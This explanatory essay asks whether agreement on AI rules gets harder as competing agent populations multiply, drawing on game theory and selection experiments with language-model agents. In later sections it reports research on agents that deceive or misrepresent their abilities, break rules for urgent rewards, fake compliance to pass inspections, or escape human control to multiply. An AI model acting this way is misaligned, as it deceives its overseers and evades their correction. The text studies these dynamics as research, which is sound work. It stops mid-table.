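# Coordinating on values and rules before populations of AI agents compete

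## What would it mean for the chance to coordinate to close?

Coordination means that several parties agree on values or rules and keep to them. For AI, the parties are mainly the companies that build the most capable systems and the states that regulate them. They might agree, for example, on how much testing a system needs before release, or on what software may do without a person's approval. Some writers think such agreement is easier to reach now than it will be once large numbers of autonomous AI systems compete for money, computing power and influence. Others expect it to become easier, because better AI will help people negotiate and check on one another, or because a disaster will force the parties to agree. The dispute draws on an older literature about whether deliberate choice or competition shapes the long-run future.

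An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on its surroundings, with little human direction. For instance, an agent repairing a faulty program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Agency comes in degrees. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) quotes a definition from OpenAI researchers, who measure agency by how adaptably a system can achieve "complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, sets a threshold. A system must do most of its tasks independently, though a person may still make the critical decisions, and it must be able to break a broad objective such as "make money" into smaller goals.

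A population of agents is a large number of agents that share an environment and that people or other programs can copy, change and delete. An example would be millions of copies of a dozen companies' shopping assistants running on the same online marketplaces.

Selection makes variants that survive or leave more copies more common, whether or not anyone intends it. It needs variation (the members differ), heredity (copies resemble their originals) and unequal propagation (some kinds leave more copies than others). Suppose that trading agents differ in how much risk they take, that copies keep their original's settings, and that firms copy whichever agents earned the most last month. The population will come to take more risk, though no firm decided that it should. Even a small advantage is enough for a rare variant to spread. One that starts as 1 percent of a population and leaves 10 percent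 more copies per round than its rivals will make up half of it after about 48 rounds. That takes about 1,200 years if each round is a human generation of 25 years, but only about seven weeks if agents are copied daily.

Losing the chance to coordinate would not guarantee a bad result. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an open market to favour honest and reliable AI models, assuming that users prefer them. Which traits competition favours depends on who copies the models and why.

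Selection causes trouble when parties face a collective action problem, where each gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. If two companies each skip a month of safety testing to get ahead of the other, neither gets ahead, and both release a less safe product.

### A change that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied still counts as a choice, because the dominant actors could have reached it by bargaining. Competition set up on purpose, such as an election, does not make a future evolutionary either. The term is neutral, since an unchosen future might turn out well.

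Assadi's main historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents and so nobody could decide the matter.

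In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that early farmers left no memoirs and offers the story of farming only as a plausible big-picture account. Even if farming did improve people's lives, it would still be an enormous change that no one chose. Assadi also distinguishes choosing an outcome beforehand from approving of it afterwards. If competition shaped digital workers to love their work, they would probably endorse the world they lived in, but that would not mean anyone had chosen it.

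A missed chance to coordinate may be hard to make up, partly because competition can settle into an equilibrium that no later technology upsets, or can change what the competitors want. If their wants change, a later generation might still coordinate well, but it would choose a future based on wants that competition had already altered.

Nick Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) takes this thought to its extreme. It imagines uploads, human minds running on computers, handing over one mental function after another to specialised modules. Uploads that don't do this are less efficient and lose out, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. In a milder scenario the workers stay conscious, but play, art and friendship disappear because uploads that do non-stop drudgery outcompete those that make time for anything else. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but uses them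 to challenge the belief that evolution can be relied on to lead somewhere good. The speed of copying adds to the worry, since a population of uploads could double in days or less.

Modern life looks like a counterexample. Couples have fewer children than they could support, and many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi believes makes them less competitive. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson attributes such freedom to income having recently grown faster than population. The extra wealth protects people who act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive. Hanson expects this protection to end unless strong central controls limit population. He imagines descendants who are basically happy and who remember our era as one when history depended on a few coordination choices. Assadi adds that technology has changed too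 fast for selection to take full effect on any one set of institutions. That is less reassuring for software, because agents that multiply daily might adapt to each new technology before the next one arrives.

The term for this kind of loss, value erosion, comes from Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who later joined Google DeepMind. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) extends the familiar worry that developers in a race will cut corners on safety to other human values. Wherever upholding a value reduces competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice that value. Dafoe suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes the mechanism more bluntly, saying that a group with an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose their resources.

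### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but hardly anyone wants in the long run. No state has ever governed the whole world, but Assadi does not rule out that one will, by consent or conquest.

Bostrom thought that only a "singleton" would be enough. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A country that taxed ruthless efficiency to protect other things would lose ground to countries that did not, so selection would resume between countries. A singleton could be a government, but it could also be a stable alliance, or even a moral code that requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough agents had adopted such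 a code and could tell who was following it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

A code of that kind comes close to Assadi's next condition, strong multilateral coordination, in which independent actors restrain one another without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, risked overfishing, so they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. On a larger scale, states limited CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

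Under the remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, groups do not need to agree. A group that can hold on to what it has, whatever its rivals do, can keep an uncompetitive way of life. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands lasted because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. No one knows whether future technology will favour defence.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, then its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

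P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government and no strong coordination)

Assadi does not argue for particular estimates, so these numbers are only an illustration. Someone who puts the three factors at 80, 60 and 70 percent gets 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34 percent. This is a floor on the probability of an evolutionary future, because a world government or a strong treaty makes it possible to avoid that future but does not guarantee it. To bring the floor below 5 percent while keeping the first two figures, the same person would have to be about 90 percent sure that defence will have a strong advantage. Lowering the chance that coordination fails from 60 to 30 percent, with the other two figures unchanged, would halve the original floor to about 17 percent.

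The premise is open to some doubt. A reader who thinks an evolutionary future is only 50 percent likely when all three conditions are missing should also cut the 34 percent to 17. The chance of extinction, or of a takeover by uncontrolled AI, lowers the figure further. In the interview, Assadi calls the multiplication "kind of goofy" and says anyone who does it should stipulate that the outcome is irreversible. Still, the exercise shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future.

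The model comes with two warnings. First, stopping value erosion may be intractable. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to stop it, minus the probability if somebody does. Value erosion is most worrying on views of history in which leaders' decisions have little effect, but on those views a deliberate effort to stop it would have little effect too. Second, prevention may raise other risks. A world government could become a tyranny, and a stable one, because its subjects would have no free country to compare it with or borrow ideas from. Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising to promote than a world government.

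Hanson's picture implies that the power of decisions varies over time, whereas the point about intractability assumes that it is more or less fixed. If it does vary, an effort to coordinate could be worthwhile in one period and futile in the next, so there could be a window for coordinating.

### What a window consists of

A window for coordination is a period when a good, lasting agreement is much more likely than it will be afterwards. This depends on how likely the parties are to agree, how long their agreement would last, and how good its terms would be. Each of these can change without the others. The main international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, but that doesn't mean its terms will suit a time when companies can mine asteroids.

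Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of reaching an agreement now is 30 percent, that an agreement has a 50 percent chance of lasting as long as it needs to, and that a lasting one has a 40 percent chance of being good. The chance of a durable and good agreement is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. If agreement later becomes half as likely and nothing else changes, that chance drops to 3 percent and the window has closed. But suppose better ways of checking compliance have meanwhile raised the chance of lasting to 80 percent, and better knowledge has raised the chance of good terms to 70 percent. The chance of a durable and good agreement is then 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 8.4 percent, so waiting has improved it even though agreement has become harder to reach.

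Under the same numbers, the early agreement has a 9 percent chance of being both durable and bad, compared with 3.6 percent for the late one. So it is not always good for a treaty to last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. For a related reason, Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, though he values the expertise that people gain by trying.

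The chance to coordinate can close because bargaining gets harder, because an agreement would no longer hold, or because early events have locked in something that good terms would have to change.

Much also depends on whether the parties agree on values or on rules. Agreeing on values means coming to want the same outcome, as when two companies sincerely want their agents never to deceive anyone. If the companies would each profit from deception but accept a ban with inspections, they have agreed on a rule, which limits what each may do while they go on wanting different outcomes. Assadi points out that a group whose members all share a goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense, although it may still have trouble sharing information. Agreement on values should therefore need less policing.

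Selection can also undo agreement on values more easily than agreement on rules. Honest agents become rarer if they lose customers to a newcomer's dishonest ones, however sincere their makers were. Bostrom saw the same weakness in any plan that relies only on preventing harmful variants from arising, because a few individuals who already have the wrong preferences are enough to defeat it. Parties that share a value may therefore still need a rule to protect it from those who don't share it.

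Those parties will probably change over time. Companies can agree on technical details among themselves, but a newcomer isn't bound by their agreement. States can impose rules on the companies in their territory, though nobody can reliably hold a state to an agreement. AI agents may later take part too, first negotiating for their owners and then perhaps for themselves. Some futurists expect very advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because a scaled-up version of today's systems might understand its own workings little better than people understand their brains. And if selection has acted on such agents for some time before they negotiate, they will bargain for the goals it has given them.

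## Why would agreement get harder as AI agents multiply?

The simplest reason is that more parties would have to keep to the same rule. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in 2027 when competing booking agents make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every agent has done its job. The operators would all gain from a rule against phantom bookings, but it is less obvious that 500 operators would find the rule harder to keep than five would.

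### More parties, more false alarms

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) gives two reasons. In a larger group, one member's cheating has a less visible effect on the result, and each member gets a smaller share if the group has to divide what it wins. Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups with "coercion or some other special device", but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument still became known as the zero contribution thesis.

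A repeated game isolates the effect of the number of parties. Suppose n operators decide each week whether to refrain from phantom bookings. Refraining costs an operator 1 unit and produces r units of benefit, which all n operators share equally. If r is between 1 and n, the group gains whenever an operator refrains, but that operator gets back only r/n, which is less than 1. If all n refrain, each earns r − 1 a week. A lone cheat earns r(n − 1)/n, which is more.

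Now suppose that after the first breach everyone gives up restraint for good. A cheat gets one good week and then nothing. Let δ stand for how much an operator values a unit of income next week compared with a unit this week, so that a patient operator has a δ close to 1. Restraint for ever is worth (r − 1)/(1 − δ), and it pays at least as well as cheating if

(r − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ r(n − 1)/n, which rearranges to δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

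With r = 3, the patience needed is 0.17 for five operators and 0.33 for 500, and it never exceeds one third. Almost any business values next week's income at least a third as much as this week's. So the number of operators alone matters little, provided that they notice every breach and never detect one that didn't happen.

The number of operators matters a great deal once operators make mistakes. Suppose each honest operator has a 1 percent chance every week of looking like a cheat, perhaps because a slow server releases a table late, and a single false alarm ends the agreement. Among five operators, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is about 5 percent, and the agreement lasts 20 weeks on average. Among 500, the chance is over 99 percent, so the agreement will almost certainly collapse in its first week. Operators who foresee this have less reason to show restraint. The patience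 they need is the earlier figure divided by 0.99ⁿ, the chance that n operators get through a week without a false alarm. With 112 or more operators, it exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would raise that limit to about 1,100 operators.

A threat to punish everybody permanently is also hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that already benefits from its own contributions can't punish free riders by stopping without harming itself. If 400 of the 500 operators show restraint, each of them still gains a net 3 × 400/500 − 1 = 1.4 units every week. They would have to give that up to punish the other 100, who may well guess that they won't.

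A large group therefore needs accurate monitoring and a punishment that hits only the cheat. The roughly 100 fishers of Alanya had both, though only half of them belonged to the local cooperative. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) explains that their daily rotation of fishing spots was easy to police because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot was sure to be there early and would catch anyone who sneaked over from a poor one. The other fishers took the victim's side because they wanted the same protection when their own turn came. They settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

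Ostrom's Alanya case counts against the view that many parties can't govern themselves. The sociologist Pamela Oliver also finds it unsurprising that larger groups often do act, since they have more resources and more potential contributors. But Alanya's rules took more than a decade of trial and error. SES Library's case file *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025) says it took 15 years to overcome the conflict and that the arrangement still isn't legally binding. Kaivanto (2018) finds that drawing lots for fishing sites is self-enforcing only where the sites yield similar catches. Where catches differ a lot, the fishers need a further arrangement to keep people at the poor sites.

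AI agents would be harder to police than fishers who drink coffee together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect people to place little trust in agents that their owners can run from anywhere and easily create or destroy. If an operator can delete an agent and restart it under another name, the agent's bad reputation does the operator little harm. People harmed by a skipped safety test may also never learn who skipped it, whereas a fisher who finds a rival at the best spot knows who broke the rules.

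### What the parties hide and what they can't promise

So far the operators have known what they would gain from a rule, but they often have to bargain over its terms first, and bargaining can fail even between two parties. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why two states would fight when war is destructive and both should prefer to settle on roughly the result they expect from fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight.

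Agreement can fail because each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan's leaders couldn't just tell Russia how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. Similarly, a company that has found a much cheaper way to train agents could claim a stronger bargaining position, but proving the claim might reveal the method. More parties mean more such secrets. Five parties form 10 pairs that might misjudge each other, and 500 form 124,750.

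But better information doesn't always produce a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, which made war more likely because Britain was unwilling to satisfy them. Powell puts more weight on Fearon's other reason, the commitment problem, in which a party can't bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repeating the game doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. The booking agreement above relied on the cheated parties surviving to punish the cheat. A bankrupt company can't punish anyone, and neither can a type of agent that nobody runs any more.

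A subtler version arises when power is shifting. A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it will want better terms. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. In Fearon's account, it may do this even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

Powell works out how large the shift must be. Agreement breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties save by not fighting. If the states are patient, this happens when

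Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the weaker state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and that the weaker state now has a 40 percent chance of winning. By fighting at once, the stronger state can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of the original prize. If the weaker state's chance is about to rise to 60 percent, it will soon be able to insist on 48 percent, which leaves the other 52, so peace is worth keeping. But if its chance is about to rise to 70 percent, it will be able to insist on 56 percent. That leaves only 44, and the stronger state does better to fight now.

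Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and of politicians who shield a policy from their successors, so the argument doesn't depend on armies. It applies when a party can use its present strength to secure a share of the future, but doing so reduces the total to be shared. An AI company might do this by releasing its agents early, before a rival's better ones are ready.

Rapid change therefore undermines early agreements as well as late ones, because a pact signed before agents multiply must still hold afterward. If everyone expects one country's agents to pull ahead, the others know that it will want new terms when they do, so they have little reason to trust its promise now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the commitment problem in particular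 creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state succeeds.

This is a problem for the view that parties should agree before the upheaval. The problem is smaller if nobody knows who will gain, because then no party can be sure that power will shift against it. The pace of the shift also matters. In the example, a rise of 30 percentage points in a single step rules out a peaceful deal, but the same rise in three equal steps, with new terms after each, does not. Parties that can't slow the shift might still get some of this benefit by reviewing their agreement more often.

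AI agents could be unusually good at keeping promises. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a system that reliably erases a secret it has been shown, which a person can't do. But the same ability makes threats more credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation more certain and left little chance of stopping a mistaken launch. If many agents bind themselves this way, some of their commitments may be incompatible.

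### Fifteen months or eleven thousand years

Negotiators also have to keep up with selection, which can be fast even when the advantage is far below the 10 percent in the earlier example. Suppose 99 percent of agents follow a rule, and following it makes them multiply 1 percent less per generation than the rest. The ratio of followers to non-followers starts at 99 to 1 and falls by 1 percent each generation, so the two groups are equal when 99 × 0.99ᵗ = 1, or after about 457 generations. That takes about 15 months at one generation a day, but about 11,000 years at the human pace of 25 years a generation.

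A human society can live with a handicap that small for centuries and revise its rules many times in the meantime. If AI agents went through a generation every day, only about one agent in 600 would still follow the rule the parties meant to protect after three years of negotiation. More generally, Trivedi and colleagues write that AI systems can change their policies in days, while an organisation might need months, and laws and cultural norms can take years.

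Hammond and colleagues explain why software can adapt so fast. Natural selection works over generations, and human culture changes as ideas spread. But developers can retrain an agent or recombine its parts almost at will, and agents can pass on huge amounts of information.

But the estimate that 457 generations would take about a year generously assumes a new generation roughly every day. Starting another copy of the same agent each morning doesn't create a new generation, because selection requires differences between agents. If operators switched to new variants only when companies released new models, say four times a year, parity would take 114 years. Operators who adjust their agents' instructions every day could reach parity much sooner.

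The direction of selection isn't fixed either. If booking sites charged agents for phantom reservations and this slowed the offenders' growth by 2 percent, the honest agents would gain ground. A 1 percent advantage is dangerous when nobody is watching, but a small penalty can cancel it. Hammond and colleagues mention that rapid change also lets researchers test predictions about selection much faster on software than on living things. Such experiments could show whether competition makes agents less cooperative.

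### Later bargainers may want something else

In the argument about speed, the parties still want the rule and are just too slow to save it. But Assadi worries that competition may change what they value before they start bargaining. Hammond and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. If developers select systems by how well they do relative to others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, and selection may favour aggression or deception.

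An agent that cares only about its rank gains nothing from the booking agreement. When r = 3, universal restraint makes every operator 2 units a week better off, but it puts no operator ahead of another. Raising r doesn't help, because the benefit goes equally to all. A population of such agents has no collective action problem to solve, because its members have no common interest in restraint.

Even agents that want a deal may disagree about what a fair one looks like. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this problem to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42 and 48 percent. In a study of fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent. AI systems from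 separate developers might differ in the same way. One might refuse any offer below a certain share because refusing protected it from exploitation during training.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help the agents agree. They would have to bargain again to choose a common standard of fairness, since each standard favours one of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than their more far-sighted successors, partly because they know less about who would gain from which terms, but it doesn't treat their success as assured. In a close race, each developer may lock in its system's bargaining habits before seeing what the other has done.

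Assadi also gives reasons why values might move closer together. Richer parties may have less to gain from fighting over more wealth. Better social science might settle political disputes that are really about facts. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover, people might come to agree on them. The first reason depends on wealth mattering less to people the more they have, which Assadi describes as a contingent fact about modern human psychology that may change. Wealth might not matter less in this way to agents that competition had shaped to acquire as much as possible.

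### Interests that grow up around the existing order

Agreement can also become harder when different people have a say, even if no one's values change. Ostrom describes Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka. The villagers fished from the beach with large nets, each divided into eight shares, and took turns by a complicated rule that gave everyone a chance at the best catches. The rule worked well with around 20 nets. An anthropologist who spent two years there never saw a quarrel over whose turn it was, although the village had three murders in that time.

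Then the population grew, and the price of fish rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. Every family now had a reason to add a net. With 20 nets in use, two brothers who split their father's share would each get 1/320 of the catch, but a brother who joined a new net would get 1/168. Although a 1933 law had capped the number of nets at 32, there were 71 by 1945 and 108 by 1966. An owner with a single share could then expect a profit in only about one year out of three.

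The villagers understood what was happening, and most fishers wanted the cap. But new investors had bought shares in several nets and hired labourers to work them. Local faction leaders wanted more nets so they could give work to their followers, and could offer politicians votes in return for registering the nets. When fighting broke out at sea over the last 24 nets, the police stayed for weeks to make sure the newcomers got their turns.

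Ostrom blames the failure on the villagers' lack of authority to enforce their own limit, rather than on numbers alone. But Alanya's rules never had to withstand a fivefold increase, since the fishery there had 45 boats in the late 1970s and 40 in 1985. In Mawelle, the limit on entry collapsed but the rule about taking turns lasted. That is discouraging for any plan to cap the number of AI agents, and somewhat less so for rules about how agents behave.

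The economist Vilfredo Pareto observed that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it and the others will barely resist. Companies that make money from unrestrained agents might be in that person's position, with the harm spread thinly over the public. Olson later argued, according to Philanthropy Daily, that lobbying groups accumulate over many decades and clog a country's politics and economy. On that view, a rule is easier to pass while the industry it would restrain is still young.

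Esteban and Ray show that the small group doesn't always win. A large group has the better chance if the burden on each member rises steeply enough as they contribute more, because it can spread the work. When doubling a contribution quadruples the burden, this holds even if the members have to divide the prize among themselves. Esteban and Ray expect the burden to rise this steeply mainly in poorer groups, whose members tend to give time. Rich groups often give money instead, so the condition is less likely to hold for them, and their lobbies tend to be small. An AI company lobbying against a limited group of campaigners would probably keep much of the small-group advantage that Pareto described.

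### How many parties are there really?

A hundred million agents could amount to only a few parties. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, since only organisations with large resources can afford to train the most advanced ones. Suppose five companies supply the models behind every booking agent, and each can change all its copies at once. The number of parties to use in the booking game is then close to five. False alarms would be rare enough to investigate, and the companies could ban phantom bookings without consulting the agents.

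The best reason to doubt that agreement must get harder as agents multiply is that many of them may run on the same few models. Whether that helps depends on who controls the agents' behaviour. A hotel's agent and a traveller's agent may run on the same model and still haggle over the price because they work for different people. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. The model's developer can forbid both agents to lie but can't make the hotel and the traveller want the same price. Relying on a few models is also risky because a flaw in one could make millions of agents break a rule at once.

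Control over agents may also spread to more people. Hammond and colleagues note that new developers have built leading models more cheaply. Open-weight models spread control further because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and the original developer can't recall the copies. Agreement becomes harder mainly as more people can independently change what agents do, and the number of copies is a poor guide to how many people can. Five companies might agree to stop phantom bookings. If someone then alters an open-weight model to keep making them, and its users get better tables, that model could become the 1 percent that starts to grow.

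## Does competition change AI agents in practice?

For several years, the claim that competition would change AI agents rested on argument alone. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that companies and armed forces that fear falling behind will hand more and more work to AI agents. They will drop the agents that do badly and build on the ones that do well, so agents will be subject to selection. Hendrycks expected this selection to spread selfish traits, such as a readiness to deceive people or gather power, because agents with those traits would be better at getting themselves kept and copied. His argument did not establish how fast agents would change, or whether the traits that spread would be the ones people feared.

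### A market that paid for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 agents at a time work on arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other didn't penalise mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote.

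Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for a replacement agent. Each market had ten runs of 25 rounds. The agents couldn't plan for any of this, because they had no memory, no feedback and no information about how the market paid. Claude also had no information about how the market paid when it rewrote the prompts.

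At the start, agents got 37 percent of the sums right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. In the market with fines, such an agent loses 215 units a round on average and would have to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the market with token charges, it loses about 210 units a round and would have to write fewer than 100 tokens per answer to break even. A typical founder would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

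By the last round, agents in the market with fines got 94 percent of the sums right and wrote 443 tokens per answer. Agents in the market that charged for tokens had cut their answers to 160 tokens, but got only 10 percent right. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines and "You are a silent calculator" in the market that charged for tokens.

The token market rewarded right and wrong answers equally, so mistakes in themselves gave an agent no advantage. Accuracy fell because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, meaning that selection for one also shifts the other. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where the maximum is 1.

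To separate selection from the effects of rewriting, the team did ten neutral runs without payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Some of the rise to 94 percent may therefore not have come from the fines. The token market is better evidence of selection, because accuracy collapsed there even though rewriting, if anything, pushed it up.

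The family trees support this. In 8 of the 10 token runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. None of the neutral runs ended this way, though both conditions replaced about two agents a round. In the neutral runs, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived.

The experiment shows that selection can change agents within 25 rounds, but not how often this happens in real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately built in the copying rule and adjusted the set-up in a pilot. They used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted. Most customers would stop paying for sums that were wrong nine times out of ten. The team accepts that bad agents will struggle where customers check the work, but notes that in some fields nobody checks it, and that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them. A market that priced both accuracy and tokens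 would be a natural next test.

The change was also easy to undo. Selection had altered the prompts but not the model, so anyone who noticed the problem and controlled all the agents could have restored the original instructions at once. The two markets differed only in what they charged for. Parties who can agree on what to pay for may therefore be able to steer selection without controlling each agent, as long as they know which other traits will change along with the one they pay for.

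### Cooperation across generations

The silent calculators had no chance to cooperate or cheat, but agents in an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) did. They played a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources so that another receives a larger amount. The better-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the ranking means little today, but the results show that the same contest can make agents more or less cooperative depending on the underlying model.

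Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that a bias in how newcomers wrote their strategies might have caused some of the change. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral runs to deal with that problem, but their agents never interact, so the runs can't establish whether selection makes agents more cooperative.

Agents can also change without selection between them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how quickly selection and learning change agents. Natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted variant starts rare. Adaptation is faster if agents pass on what they have learned,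 and faster still if they also generate and choose their own variants, provided that they learn well enough. Competition may therefore change agents sooner through what they and their developers learn from it than by bankrupting some agents and replacing them with others.

### When finishing the task means breaking a rule

Experiments of 10 or 25 generations can't show where selection leads in the long run. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to study this, in which agents must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For instance, an assistant might have to decide whether to send or withhold a sensitive document that someone urgently requests.

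In the model, a lineage is a population of copies that share a way of choosing between the task and the rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these choices, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that made that choice multiply, and the rest disappear. If the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations, an agent that always finishes the task has the best odds of surviving any one generation. But if every copy always finishes the task, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which takes five generations on average.

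A lineage does better by dividing its copies. If a share f of them finish the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

where m is the number of copies that each successful agent leaves. This is highest when f = p, so the fastest-growing lineage has 80 percent of its copies finish the task and 20 percent obey the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage survives.

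Brennan and colleagues compare three policies across 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward breaking the rule. Agents that always finish the task survive for an average of 1.6 generations. Agents that give the task and the rule fixed weights survive, but a large enough reward can get them to break the rule. For example, the assistant will almost certainly send a document it should never share if the request is urgent enough. Even with the best possible weights, their lineage would be less than a thousandth the size of an ideal one after 100 generations. The most successful policy keeps count of what people have rewarded in each kind of situation and acts accordingly. It overtakes the fixed-weight policy after about 1,260 generations.

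Training shapes the agents' policy toward whatever their environment rewards. If developers later train the agents in a test environment that scores only task completion, each round removes some of what people taught them. Longer experience with people makes that teaching harder to reverse, but agents with limited memory retain less of it.

The case for mixed behaviour also depends on all copies facing the same verdict. If each copy had a different customer who judged independently, the fastest-growing lineage in the 80 percent example would always finish the task. A regulator that removed every offending copy at once could therefore protect restraint in a way that customers who drop agents one by one do not. Real markets probably fall between these two cases, and copying is rarely all-or-nothing.

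### Penalties that breed fakers

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model what happens when people limit the copying of agents they judge to be misbehaving. The model has four types of agent. Self-directed agents put all their resources into multiplying, while compliant agents spend some on helping people. Fakers are self-directed but spend resources on looking compliant, and escapers spend resources on multiplying where people can't stop them.

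Suppose an agent loses 10 percent of its copies by complying, 15 percent by faking compliance and 20 percent by escaping. Inspectors misjudge one in ten self-directed agents and one in ten compliant agents. The penalty is the share of its copies that an agent loses when inspectors judge it self-directed. The table gives each type's growth relative to that of an unpenalised self-directed agent.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faker | Escaper | Fastest-growing |
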